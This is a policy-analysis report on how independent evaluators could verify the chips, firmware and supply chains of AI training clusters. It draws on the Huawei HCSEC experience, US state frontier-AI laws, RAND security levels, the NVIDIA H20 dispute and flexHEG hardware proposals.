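A sample can also be unreliable if it is chosen for convenience. Testing every accelerator in a few racks is much easier than visiting hundreds of racks to test one accelerator in each. Five racks of 72 contain 360 accelerators, which would be more than enough for the 1% case if each accelerator were chosen at random from the whole cluster. But if an attacker altered every accelerator in 1% of the racks and no others, five randomly chosen racks would have only a 4.9% chance of including an altered one.

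The tested machines must also be the ones the certificate covers, with none swapped before or after the test. One US criminal case involves alleged substitution of this kind. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men, including Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses so that Supermicro's compliance team would think the real servers were still there. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

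The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in its August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If most of them were replicas, switching on even a handful would probably have exposed the fraud. Counting boxes and stickers has almost no chance of detecting a good replica, so *s* is close to zero and counting more boxes doesn't help.

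Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises prosecutors' additional claims that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with the buyer's executives to manage access during audits. If the company under inspection decides which rooms to open, an evaluator who picks machines at random within those rooms still doesn't have a random sample of the whole cluster.

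These are mostly still allegations. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts, while Liaw denies the charges and the third man has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. The case concerned where the servers were, not whether anyone had tampered with them, but an evaluator of firmware or chips would also have to establish that the machines they were testing were genuine.

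A signed manifest would have made the alleged trick harder, because a non-working replica can't answer a challenge that needs the original server's key. But a genuine server elsewhere might answer over a network, a relay problem that NVIDIA's engineers consider unsolved. An operator could also install clean machines for the visit and swap them out afterwards, so an evaluator needs a way to recognise the same machines later.

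### Dissecting a few chips or checking every machine

The most thorough test of a chip destroys it, which makes the larger samples in the table impractical. Testing one Blackwell accelerator this way would take nearly seven years of microscope time, so a sample of 299 would take about 2,000 years. More and faster microscopes would shorten this, but the operator would still lose 299 working accelerators.

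How much this matters depends on where the change was made. A foundry prints many chips from the same set of photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, so a change to the masks reaches every chip made with them. In that case *p* could be close to 100%, and dissecting a handful of chips would be enough if the change were visible under a microscope. Lot numbers can help the evaluator judge which other chips the result applies to, but the evaluator has to trust whoever recorded them.

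Someone who tampers with equipment after it leaves the factory can choose a few targets, and dissection is then very unlikely to reach them. Attestation and manifest checks can cover every server that supports them, so the evaluator doesn't have to sample, but neither method examines a chip's circuits. For a hardware trojan, *s* is therefore close to zero with these checks, whether the evaluator checks 300 machines or all 440,000.

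Accelerators should survive infrared imaging, and one imaging machine could cover 299 of them in a few weeks of continuous work, plus the time needed to remove and refit the cooling equipment. But a few accelerators with genuine keys and slightly altered circuits could pass attestation, go undetected in infrared images and be missed by a sample small enough to dissect.

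## Keeping a certificate valid when products and suppliers change

Even a perfect sample shows only the state of a cluster when the evaluator tested it. The UK's long record of evaluating Huawei equipment shows how evaluations go out of date. Some of HCSEC's findings became less useful when Huawei released another version of a product, or when a supplier stopped supporting the software inside it. The most damaging change was a US trade rule, although it did not alter any equipment already installed in Britain.

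### One base station in five versions

HCSEC's two-year target was measured in products, and a product could have several versions. In 2019 HCSEC had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for just four telecoms operators.

The NCSC had wanted Huawei to supply one version to every UK operator and to sell the same version widely abroad. HCSEC could then have studied a single body of code and used the results of analysis in other countries. Huawei said its versions all came from one global product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2020 that it had no evidence of this. The Board also found that Huawei's patches to the product line were extremely large, so HCSEC could save little time by reviewing only the changes.

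Some of the variation probably came from Huawei's practice of testing and modifying products for each operator's settings. The Board accepted that this made the equipment more reliable in each operator's network, but warned that it could hide serious problems. It had also found it hard to be confident that Huawei would fix a flaw in every version after HCSEC found it in one. A good evaluation of one operator's base station was therefore weak evidence about another's.

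Customers could not easily find out which equipment HCSEC had examined. In 2019 a member of Parliament asked the Cabinet Office about the risks of HCSEC evaluating 5G equipment after operators had deployed it. In a reply reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office said that the operators' commercial rollout drove the evaluation plan. It declined to give further details of what HCSEC had and had not evaluated, calling them commercially sensitive.

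### Replacing an operating system

Many of Huawei's circuit boards ran an old version of an outside company's real-time operating system, which equipment uses when it must respond within strict time limits. The version was due to lose support in 2020, which would make it harder to get fixes for new flaws. In 2018 the Oversight Board and the telecoms operators told Huawei that they could not accept relying on it in the long term.

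Huawei agreed with the operators in 2019 that it would either move each circuit board to Huawei RTOS, an operating system it maintained itself, or replace the board. The table combines figures the HCSEC Oversight Board gave in its 2020 report with those it gave a year later.

| What had happened by the end of 2020 | Share of affected boards |
|---|---|
| Updated or replaced by the end of 2019 | 17% |
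| Updated or replaced during 2020 | 35% |
| Reached the end of their supported life during 2020 | 23% |
| Still in use, still in support and awaiting work | 25% |

The Board called this progress remarkable during a pandemic, since engineers often had to visit the boards in person. But Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 52% of the boards. The Board did not say whether the operators had removed the 23% that reached the end of their supported life. Any still in service would have been more worrying than before.

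Several things slowed the work. It didn't begin in the networks until 18 months after the NCSC pointed out the problem. Huawei had also combined the operating system and the application in some products, which made it harder to patch one without the other. Some boards had too little memory or processing power for a software fix, so the operators needed new hardware.

The replacement raised a new concern because Huawei RTOS was built on a version of Linux that others maintained, and the NCSC found Huawei's plans for keeping it up to date unsustainable. An evaluator who had approved the old boards would have had to assess a different operating system, and would have had no good reason to expect Huawei to maintain it.

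Unlike most of HCSEC's problems, this one was predictable. Software suppliers usually announce end-of-support dates years ahead, so an evaluator can ask for every component's date at the start. A certificate should expire no later than the earliest of those dates unless the vendor has a credible plan for replacing that component.

### What the 2019 US listing changed

On 16 May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. It later added Huawei UK, which HCSEC was part of. The listing delayed or blocked some of the tools and equipment HCSEC needed for its evaluations, but HCSEC kept to its schedule that year.

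The restrictions had a limited effect on Huawei's products at first. They mostly applied to equipment with more than 25% American content, according to the NCSC's summary of its analysis, published in 2020. Huawei concluded that many of its products fell below that threshold, and said it had stockpiled the components it needed for the rest. This gave it time to replace American parts, in many cases with chips designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon.

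HCSEC began analysing the redesigned products in late 2019. The Oversight Board warned that the extra hardware analysis could reduce the number of products HCSEC could evaluate, and therefore the number that operators could use.

The NCSC still thought the work was manageable. In January 2020 it advised operators to limit their use of equipment from high-risk vendors, and to use a vendor's equipment only if the NCSC had designed and was overseeing a strategy for managing the risk from that vendor. Huawei was the only vendor with such a strategy, and HCSEC was a fundamental part of it.

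### The May 2020 rule

On 15 May 2020 the US tightened its restrictions on Huawei by amending the foreign-produced direct product rule. The amendment covered items made outside the US with American technology, software or manufacturing equipment, however small the American contribution. Other companies now needed a US licence to make Huawei-designed chips with such equipment and deliver them to Huawei. This applied even to chips that Huawei had designed years earlier, because nearly all chipmakers use some American tools.

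A second restriction covered transfers to Huawei's own companies, apparently including HCSEC. The NCSC read this to mean that Huawei could no longer send HCSEC the affected equipment, or its designs and binaries. It concluded that the rule as written prevented HCSEC from working effectively, and that the UK's strategy was not viable while that was the case.

Even if HCSEC could continue, the NCSC had to consider what Huawei would be able to supply. It set out four possibilities.

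| Scenario | The NCSC's assessment |
|---|---|
| Huawei supplies equipment in breach of the US rule | Huawei ruled this out, and the UK would not accept it. The US might retaliate with an order that stopped Huawei from supporting existing equipment. |
| Huawei switches to other companies' general-purpose processors | Some changes would be simple, but important parts would need major redesign. Huawei's record gave little confidence that it could do this securely, and the US could easily extend the rule to these processors. |
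| Huawei or a partner builds equipment largely without US technology | This would normally take decades. Rushed, untested design tools would probably make quality much worse. |
| The US removes or relaxes the sanctions | Unlikely. |

The third scenario would have been the hardest for HCSEC. Besides the finished equipment, it would have had to examine new software for designing chips and new machinery for making them. The NCSC did not think HCSEC could do this while keeping up its other evaluations, or that it could recruit enough specialists to expand. As far as the NCSC knew, no mature versions of these tools existed anywhere, so even a much larger laboratory might not have been able to tell whether they were trustworthy.

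The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in Huawei's later equipment would be "extremely challenging" and might be impossible. This was partly a forecast about American policy and Huawei's engineering. The NCSC acknowledged that the American rule was complicated and might not be final, and that Huawei was still studying it. But the NCSC did not have to show that the new equipment would be insecure, because an evaluator who expects to be unable to check a product already has good reason not to vouch for it.

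### Old equipment, new equipment and fibre

The NCSC continued to apply the strategy to equipment that Huawei had not adapted to comply with the May 2020 rule, including 5G equipment, whether or not operators had already installed it. The strategy no longer covered adapted 5G equipment or adapted equipment for carrying data between sites, so operators could not use either.

Fibre broadband was an exception. Huawei and Nokia were the two main suppliers of fibre equipment, and the NCSC feared that depending on Nokia alone would be an even greater risk. It planned to keep covering Huawei's adapted equipment for a short transition, subject to talks with the operators. The NCSC said it would have recommended against buying this equipment in almost any other circumstances. It also warned that HCSEC might be unable to provide enough assurance, in which case operators would have to delay their rollouts.

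The NCSC decided against removing all of Huawei's equipment because replacing so much of the national network quickly could cause outages and distract operators from other attacks. Permission to use equipment can therefore be a poor guide to how much an evaluator trusts it. The NCSC had more confidence in Huawei's old 5G equipment than in its adapted fibre equipment, but was prepared to allow both.

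To keep HCSEC running, Huawei and the NCSC moved it on 1 November 2020 to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, a new company that was not on the US list and existed only to hold HCSEC. Huawei still owned the company indirectly, and HCSEC kept the same yearly audits and the same rules protecting its independence. The move dealt with HCSEC's legal position but did not make Huawei's redesigned products easier to evaluate.

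### From evaluation to removal

Until 2020 the UK managed high-risk vendors through HCSEC, administrative agreements and official advice, according to *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020*, the government's assessment of the planned law. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers power to issue binding orders.

In July 2020 the UK government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) reports that this became a legal requirement on 13 October 2022, through a direction to 35 telecoms operators. The direction banned new Huawei equipment in 5G networks immediately. It also required operators to remove Huawei from the core of their networks by the end of 2023 and to reduce its share of full-fibre access networks to 35% by the end of October 2023. The government had extended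 both deadlines because a few operators might otherwise have had outages.

The direction also stopped operators from installing sanctions-affected Huawei equipment in full-fibre networks, which ended the exception the NCSC had proposed for new fibre equipment. But the announcement gave no date for removing Huawei's older equipment from those networks, so someone would still have to monitor it.

The Board's last published report covers 2020. In it, the Board expected the new law to raise security standards for every vendor and to let the NCSC offer better assurance about Huawei. Without later reports, the public cannot tell whether the law has done either.

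The trade publication TelcoTitans reported in June 2024, in *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, that the Board's work had ended. It quoted the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as saying that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced the Board. There seems to be no official public notice of the closure or its date. HCSEC's status is also unclear. The most recent public report seems to be from City AM, which said, apparently in mid-2023, that work was continuing in Banbury.

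In August 2026 the UK government asked for views on how well the 2021 law was working (*Call for evidence on the impact and effectiveness*, 2026). It was also seeking similar powers over vendors in other essential services, including data centres, through amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that a minister could order a company to stop buying from a vendor, or to modify, disable or remove equipment it already has.

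The bill was still in progress in Parliament after the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Under the proposals, ministers could withhold the vendor's name and forbid a data centre's operator from discussing the order. A returning evaluator might then find that the operator had replaced hundreds of parts and could not explain why. The operator would also need the government's written approval to hire an outside specialist to help it comply, which could limit who was allowed to check the replacements.

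### Did the evaluation fail?

HCSEC's critics can point out that after ten years of evaluation, Huawei's software still fell short of the NCSC's expectations and the government was ordering operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment. For several years, the Oversight Board had also declared the risks sufficiently mitigated, before it recognised how little HCSEC could establish about Huawei's binaries. Operators bought equipment during those years, and some of it later needed expensive repairs.

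Huawei and the Board both took the opposite view, that finding defects showed the system was working. But they could also have taken it as good news if HCSEC had found few defects, so it is hard to see what they would have counted as failure.

How people used HCSEC's findings is better evidence. The House of Commons Defence Committee relied on them in *The Security of 5G* (2020) when it agreed that Huawei was a high-risk vendor. The NCSC used them to direct repairs, and its knowledge of HCSEC's capacity helped it judge which future products HCSEC would be unable to evaluate. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, called HCSEC one of the best tools for reducing the risks from Huawei in *How the UK Can Lead in 5G and 6G Security and Standards*. It recommended more funding for HCSEC whether or not the ban lasted.

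But HCSEC's findings alone did not cause the ban. In January 2020, after two reports that gave only limited assurance, the government still allowed Huawei a restricted role in 5G. Its announcement of the 2022 direction attributes the ban to US sanctions. The NCSC said their effect on Huawei's supply chain had made the security of its products unmanageable. In July 2020, TelcoTitans gave a more political explanation, that the Trump administration had forced the NCSC to act. Both may be right, since the sanctions increased the pressure on Britain and made Huawei's products harder to evaluate.

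HCSEC was fairly successful at finding problems in Huawei's equipment. But it had no power to make Huawei improve its software development, and it could not vouch for products whose chips and design tools did not yet exist.

When a vendor is removed, the replacement equipment still needs evaluation because it may have flaws of its own. RUSI's *High-Risk ICT Vendors and Critical Infrastructure*, an October 2026 comparison of British, German and Spanish policy, recommends that vendor restrictions complement wider security measures rather than replace them.

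### How quickly a cluster changes

An AI cluster changes faster than a telephone network. NVIDIA's release numbers for its DGX B300 server appear to give the year and month. If they do, the server's BMC firmware and BIOS both changed at least once in the eight months between November 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, an evaluator on HCSEC's two-year cycle would miss at least two rounds of changes.

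A single cluster operator may have fewer versions to manage than four competing telephone companies. It has good reasons to run the same firmware on all its machines of one type, and attestation can help confirm that it does. But a new type of machine, such as Vera Rubin, brings new firmware and new chips.

Growth can make a certificate out of date even if nobody touches the original machines. If a site doubled its capacity every seven months, the rate Epoch AI found for the largest one, and kept all its old machines, the share of its capacity that an evaluation still covered after *t* months would be

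share = 2^(−*t*/7)

The inspected share would fall to about 30% after one year and 9% after two. Most sites grow more slowly, but an evaluator at a fast-growing one would have to keep inspecting new machines to maintain the same coverage.

Different kinds of evidence would go out of date at different rates. A firmware update can reach every machine in a few days, and the earlier code review and binary match then apply only to software the cluster no longer runs. An inspection of a chip's circuits stays valid longer, because an update cannot change the circuits. It remains useful for other chips made from the same design and photomasks, but not for the next generation or a version the vendor has revised. Attestation is easy to repeat every day, but a new report is of little use if nobody has reviewed the firmware version it lists.

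Suppliers can also change while the server's model name stays the same. The B300 server's drives and power supplies can each come from either of two makers, so two machines of the same model may contain different firmware. If a shortage or a trade rule forced NVIDIA to add a third supplier, the evaluator would need access to that company's source code and perhaps its chips. Sanctions could also stop a supplier from fixing firmware that the evaluator had already approved.

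Trade rules could affect the evaluator directly, as they did HCSEC. The US already restricts exports of advanced NVIDIA chips, so a laboratory in another country might need an American licence to receive accelerators or their design files. A vendor-owned laboratory could lose its access if the vendor were sanctioned. An evaluator would be safer if it were a separate organisation from the start and obtained the necessary licences before anyone relied on its certificates.

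Urgent repairs are harder to plan for. If attackers are already using a flaw in a BMC, the operator should install the fix immediately, even though the evaluator has not reviewed it. Waiting would keep the certificate accurate but leave the cluster open to attack. However, a patch can also create new risks. Huawei's broadband patch repaired some flaws but introduced another. The certificate could let the operator install the patch at once and suspend the claims about that component until the evaluator had reviewed the patch. That would work only if the evaluator could finish each review before the next urgent patch arrived.

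## What laws, standards and proposals ask of AI data centres

To return after every update, an evaluator needs a lasting right to enter the site and see the code. HCSEC had its access because Huawei wanted to sell equipment in Britain. Three American states now impose security duties on the largest AI developers, but none of their laws gives an outsider a clear right to examine chips or firmware.

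### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate companies that train "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The duty most relevant to hardware is the same in California, New York and Illinois. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that includes its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" (the numbers a model learns in training). The New York State Assembly (2026) used the same words in its bill to amend the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois repeats them. The clause does not mention chips, firmware or suppliers.

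A developer writes its own framework, so it could probably satisfy the clause by describing only its encryption and access controls. It could also reasonably conclude that protecting weights means checking the BMCs, since whoever controls a BMC may control the server that holds the weights.

The incident-reporting rules leave a similar gap. All three texts count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that found malicious firmware copying its weights to a foreign government might not have to report it under that clause.

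| Law | In force | Independent audit | Duty that names hardware or firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required | None in the main duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not required | None in the main duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 | Every year | None in the main duties |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference between the three laws. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have access to experts in frontier model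 safety, but the text does not require access to experts in chips or firmware.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own published framework. An audit could therefore cover hardware indirectly. If a developer promised in its framework to verify the firmware on every server, the auditor would have to check whether it had done so, and the state could fine the developer up to $1 million for a first violation if it had not. This may give cautious companies a reason to leave such promises out of their frameworks.

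Auditors have a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but the developer can make them read those materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. HCSEC, which kept Huawei's code for years, could not have worked under those restrictions. The right also seems to cover only the developer. An auditor hired by Anthropic, which does not own Colossus 2, would have no obvious power to open a rack there, let alone to demand source code from NVIDIA.

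The developer must publish a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days, and the version that state officials can request may also contain redactions. DLA Piper (2026) sees the three laws as an emerging national standard for transparency about advanced AI. Such a standard would cover how developers manage their models but leave the hardware largely to them.

### What companies have published

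No AI developer or cloud company seems to have published an outside assessment of the chips and firmware in a whole training cluster. AMD's S.A.F.E. report covers the firmware of one accelerator, the MI300X, and a few other reviews cover other parts.

Amazon commissioned NCC Group to review the design of Nitro, the cards and firmware that control its cloud servers, and published the review in 2023. NCC Group found no gap that would undermine Amazon's claim that its staff cannot access customers' data on those servers. A design review can expose design flaws, but it does not show what any particular server is running.

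Google published a deeper review the same year. With Intel's cooperation, Google's researchers spent nine months studying TDX, an Intel technology that protects virtual machines, and confirmed ten security problems. This review by an Intel customer is good evidence about Intel's code, but anyone who distrusted Google as a cluster operator would need another evaluator.

### RAND's five security levels

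*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, is the most influential attempt to set out how secure an AI data centre should be. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should probably be able to stop. The study covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-authored the study.

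| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
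| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The supply chain matters most at the top two security levels, because a state agency has the resources to corrupt a supplier and wait. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists the equipment a company buys, the outside code it uses and the vendors with access to its information as separate routes of attack.

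The most detailed later work on the highest level is a first draft from a non-profit group of security specialists, many from AI companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Their draft requires companies to:

- keep an inventory of components ranked by importance, and buy from approved suppliers
- assess those suppliers continuously, and pass the same requirements down to their subcontractors
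- use more than one supplier where they can
- test components for counterfeits and tampering, including by physical inspection.

For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a backdoor in one would not expose the traffic. Wheeler's test for corrupted compilers similarly assumes that two unrelated suppliers will not share a flaw.

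The draft also requires accelerators to have their own root of trust, keep the host server out of their memory without relying on the host's software, encrypt the data they exchange and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues report that current chips fall short of these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, depends on the host processor to protect its memory and verify code, and commercial designs generally exclude physical attacks. They warn companies to approach chip vendors early because new security features take years to develop.

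The draft would be the most demanding public standard for the hardware of an AI data centre, but it would not necessarily produce an independent certificate. For the building requirements, which come from American rules for handling secret intelligence, it replaces the government accreditor with the company's own chief security officer or site manager. An operator that wanted to protect itself from spies could accept this arrangement, but it would not satisfy a customer or foreign government that suspected the operator.

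In 2024 SecurityWeek reported that RAND thought some of the necessary security measures could take five years to put in place. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility that companies could build now with proven technology, using strict partitions and one-way data links. This facility would run finished models. Training is probably harder to isolate, because developers keep changing the code and thousands of accelerators have to exchange data constantly.

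### American standards in preparation

NIST has begun work on official guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft released in July, analyses threats to the computers in an AI data centre, with separate discussions of BMCs and start-up firmware. The guidance is voluntary for private companies. It leaves the supply chain, the building and the staff to a related project, so it does not yet cover much of what an evaluator would need to check before the machines arrive.

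Voluntary guidance can become compulsory through contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the US government already requires contractors to follow other NIST publications. Agencies could eventually require this one too. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop that month listed presentations of the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for the whole data centre.

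Existing standards have gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* singles out management systems, including baseboard management controllers and the tools that install firmware, because an attacker who takes over one can spread through a cluster. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that DARPA hire two managers to fund research, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain.

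Military buyers may be the first to set integrity requirements for AI hardware and firmware. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* describes section 1513 of the 2026 US defence act as a procurement framework that covers counterfeit parts, tampering, and the hardware and firmware that AI systems run on. Eclypsium sells products for meeting such requirements, so it has an interest in reading the section broadly.

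### The H20 dispute

All these laws and standards depend on a government that can write rules for the companies concerned. In July 2025, China and NVIDIA had a public dispute that such rules could not settle.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 accelerator and provide supporting documents. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for chips that report their location, and claims by unnamed American experts that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut down this way.

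NVIDIA denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He argued that chips should never have them, because hackers would find and exploit them.

Outsiders had no good way to test the denial. NVIDIA's attestation reports would not have helped, because they depend on trusting NVIDIA. Chinese laboratories could buy H20s and take them apart, but without the layout files and source code they could have found a backdoor only by luck or great effort, and could not have ruled one out. The US government would have been unlikely to let NVIDIA share these files with them, and the Chinese government would have had little reason to believe an American laboratory.

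The accusation is weak because no evidence has been published. Chinese officials were also encouraging companies to buy domestic chips, so they stood to gain from doubts about NVIDIA's. But the suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress had proposed location checks for exported chips. Britain's case against Huawei was far stronger because HCSEC could list specific faults in specific products, and Huawei accepted the findings. NVIDIA had the same commercial motive to cooperate as Huawei, but there was no evaluator that the American and Chinese governments would both have accepted.

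### What the UN's advisers proposed

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief, considers how countries could check each other's claims about advanced AI. It focuses on computing hardware because developers need a lot of it, it is hard to hide, and few companies make it. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

According to a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, rivals would need to audit the hardware and software together to be confident that neither contained secret backdoors. They would also need stronger protection for chips on the way to the data centre. The brief does not explain how to audit them when the vendor is a suspect.

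The brief's experts disagreed about whether verification hardware could work between states. The optimists thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. With estimates that far apart, a government would be unwise to sign a treaty that depended on the hardware being ready by a certain date.

Ruiloba Portilla surveys ways to spread verification across several methods. Inspectors could check a data centre's design during construction, follow a random sample of chips from factory to destruction, interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Each method has its own weaknesses, and interviews are less reliable when people lie well. But a country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several unrelated checks, some of which would work even if a chip's reports were false.

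### A separate processor to watch the accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are the best-developed proposal for new hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) is the main technical study, written for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The design puts a small "guarantee processor" beside each accelerator or group of accelerators, and seals them together inside an enclosure that reveals tampering.

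Suppose two countries have agreed a limit on the number of operations in a training run. In the strongest version of the design, which Petrie and Aarne call the interlock, a check would work roughly like this:

1. All data going into or out of the accelerator passes through a point that the guarantee processor can read.
2. The guarantee processors encrypt the traffic between accelerators and control the keys, so they know which accelerators are working together.
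3. They compare the work with the agreed limit, inside the enclosure.
4. They sign a certificate stating that the run stayed within the limit, without revealing the model, the data or the code.

The rules can change later, but only if enough of the parties named in advance approve the update.

| What a party has to trust today | What flexHEG changes | What it would have to trust instead |
|---|---|---|
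| The accelerator's reports about its own work | The guarantee processor observes the traffic for itself | That no data can bypass the guarantee processor |
| An auditor with access to secret code and models | The check happens inside the enclosure | The checking program, and whoever can approve changes to it |
| The accelerator vendor's closed design | The guarantee processor can have a public design | That the factory built the public design |
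| The operator's promise not to tamper | The enclosure shows or responds to tampering | That nobody can open it undetected |

FlexHEG is meant to make certain claims about a cluster's work believable even if the accelerator cannot be trusted. This aim is narrower than certifying integrity but perhaps more achievable. FlexHEG would not certify the accelerator itself, and one with a hardware trojan could still produce wrong results or sabotage a training run.

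The guarantee processor then becomes the chip that everyone has to inspect. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing randomly chosen chips with it under a microscope. This should be easier than inspecting an accelerator, since the processor can be smaller and simpler and contains no trade secrets. But they also want it to be fast enough to recheck a sample of the accelerator's work, which takes about 1/192 of a Blackwell's computing power. If transistor count scaled with computing power, the processor would need very roughly a billion transistors. Puschner and colleagues missed changes on a chip with about 1.5 million cells, so a fast guarantee processor could be too complex to inspect reliably.

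Another suggestion is to buy three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and go with the majority. If each has an independent probability *q* of being compromised, the chance that at least two are is

*P* = 3*q*² − 2*q*³

If *q* is 10%, this chance is 2.8%. But the chance that at least one of the three is compromised rises to 27%, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a single compromised processor might be able to disrupt the accelerator. Three companies that use the same factory or design software would also not be independent.

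The enclosure is another weak point. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the American standard for physical protection. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably break the best current enclosures. Accelerators are harder to seal than those devices because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat and coolant has to flow in and out. Sealing a whole rack would be easier than sealing each chip, but replacing a single failed part could then require breaking the seal.

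By April 2025 engineers had built one flexHEG prototype, which measured an accelerator's power use in fine detail. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing software that uses existing processors to keep signed records of training. Since then, nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated the full design, with the interlock and a sealed enclosure around a modern accelerator. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they also estimated that building the features into accelerators and waiting for older chips to be retired would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer started work. That makes 2027 unrealistic for anything except a version added to existing machines.

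For some uses, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator if anyone tampered with it. Petrie and Aarne present this as a way to make promises about future use credible. After the H20 dispute, a Chinese buyer might see it as the kill switch that NVIDIA had denied building. A public design would help if both sides could confirm that the chips matched it. The scheme in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* avoids this difficulty, but its designers would have to show that repeated computations and simple sensors are enough.

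### What nuclear inspectors tried

Arms-control engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light.

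Both sides then have to trust the same instrument. The host country must be sure that the instrument does not store or transmit secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it to show a green light for a fake. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such instruments from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They made considerable technical progress but never put the system into use.

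Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the two countries had to design an information barrier that a state without access to warhead secrets could trust. They built prototypes together from simple, inexpensive electronics and practised inspections with harmless radioactive sources instead of weapons. Joint design lets both sides understand how an instrument should work, but it does not show that the instrument used in an inspection is the one they designed.

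Custody is especially awkward because the host will not let inspectors take home an instrument that has measured a real warhead, in case it contains secrets. Inspectors therefore want several identical copies, so they can use one and dismantle the rest. If they choose one of ten at random for the measurement, a host that altered one copy has a 10% chance that they use the altered one, and a host that altered two or more leaves at least one among the nine they dismantle. This works if dismantling an instrument reliably exposes changes and nobody can alter the chosen copy afterwards.

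An evaluator could use the same approach for guarantee processors, since a factory can make cheap spares. It would be useless for accelerators in a working cluster, because dismantling nine out of ten would destroy the cluster.

In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser took a different approach and built an information barrier using the 6502, a 1975 processor found in early home computers. Its manufacturers could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, which makes a planted backdoor unlikely, and its few thousand transistors are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope. Blackwell is far too complex to examine this way, and everyone who makes it knows what customers will use it for. The approach suits sensors and other simple monitoring equipment much better than training chips.

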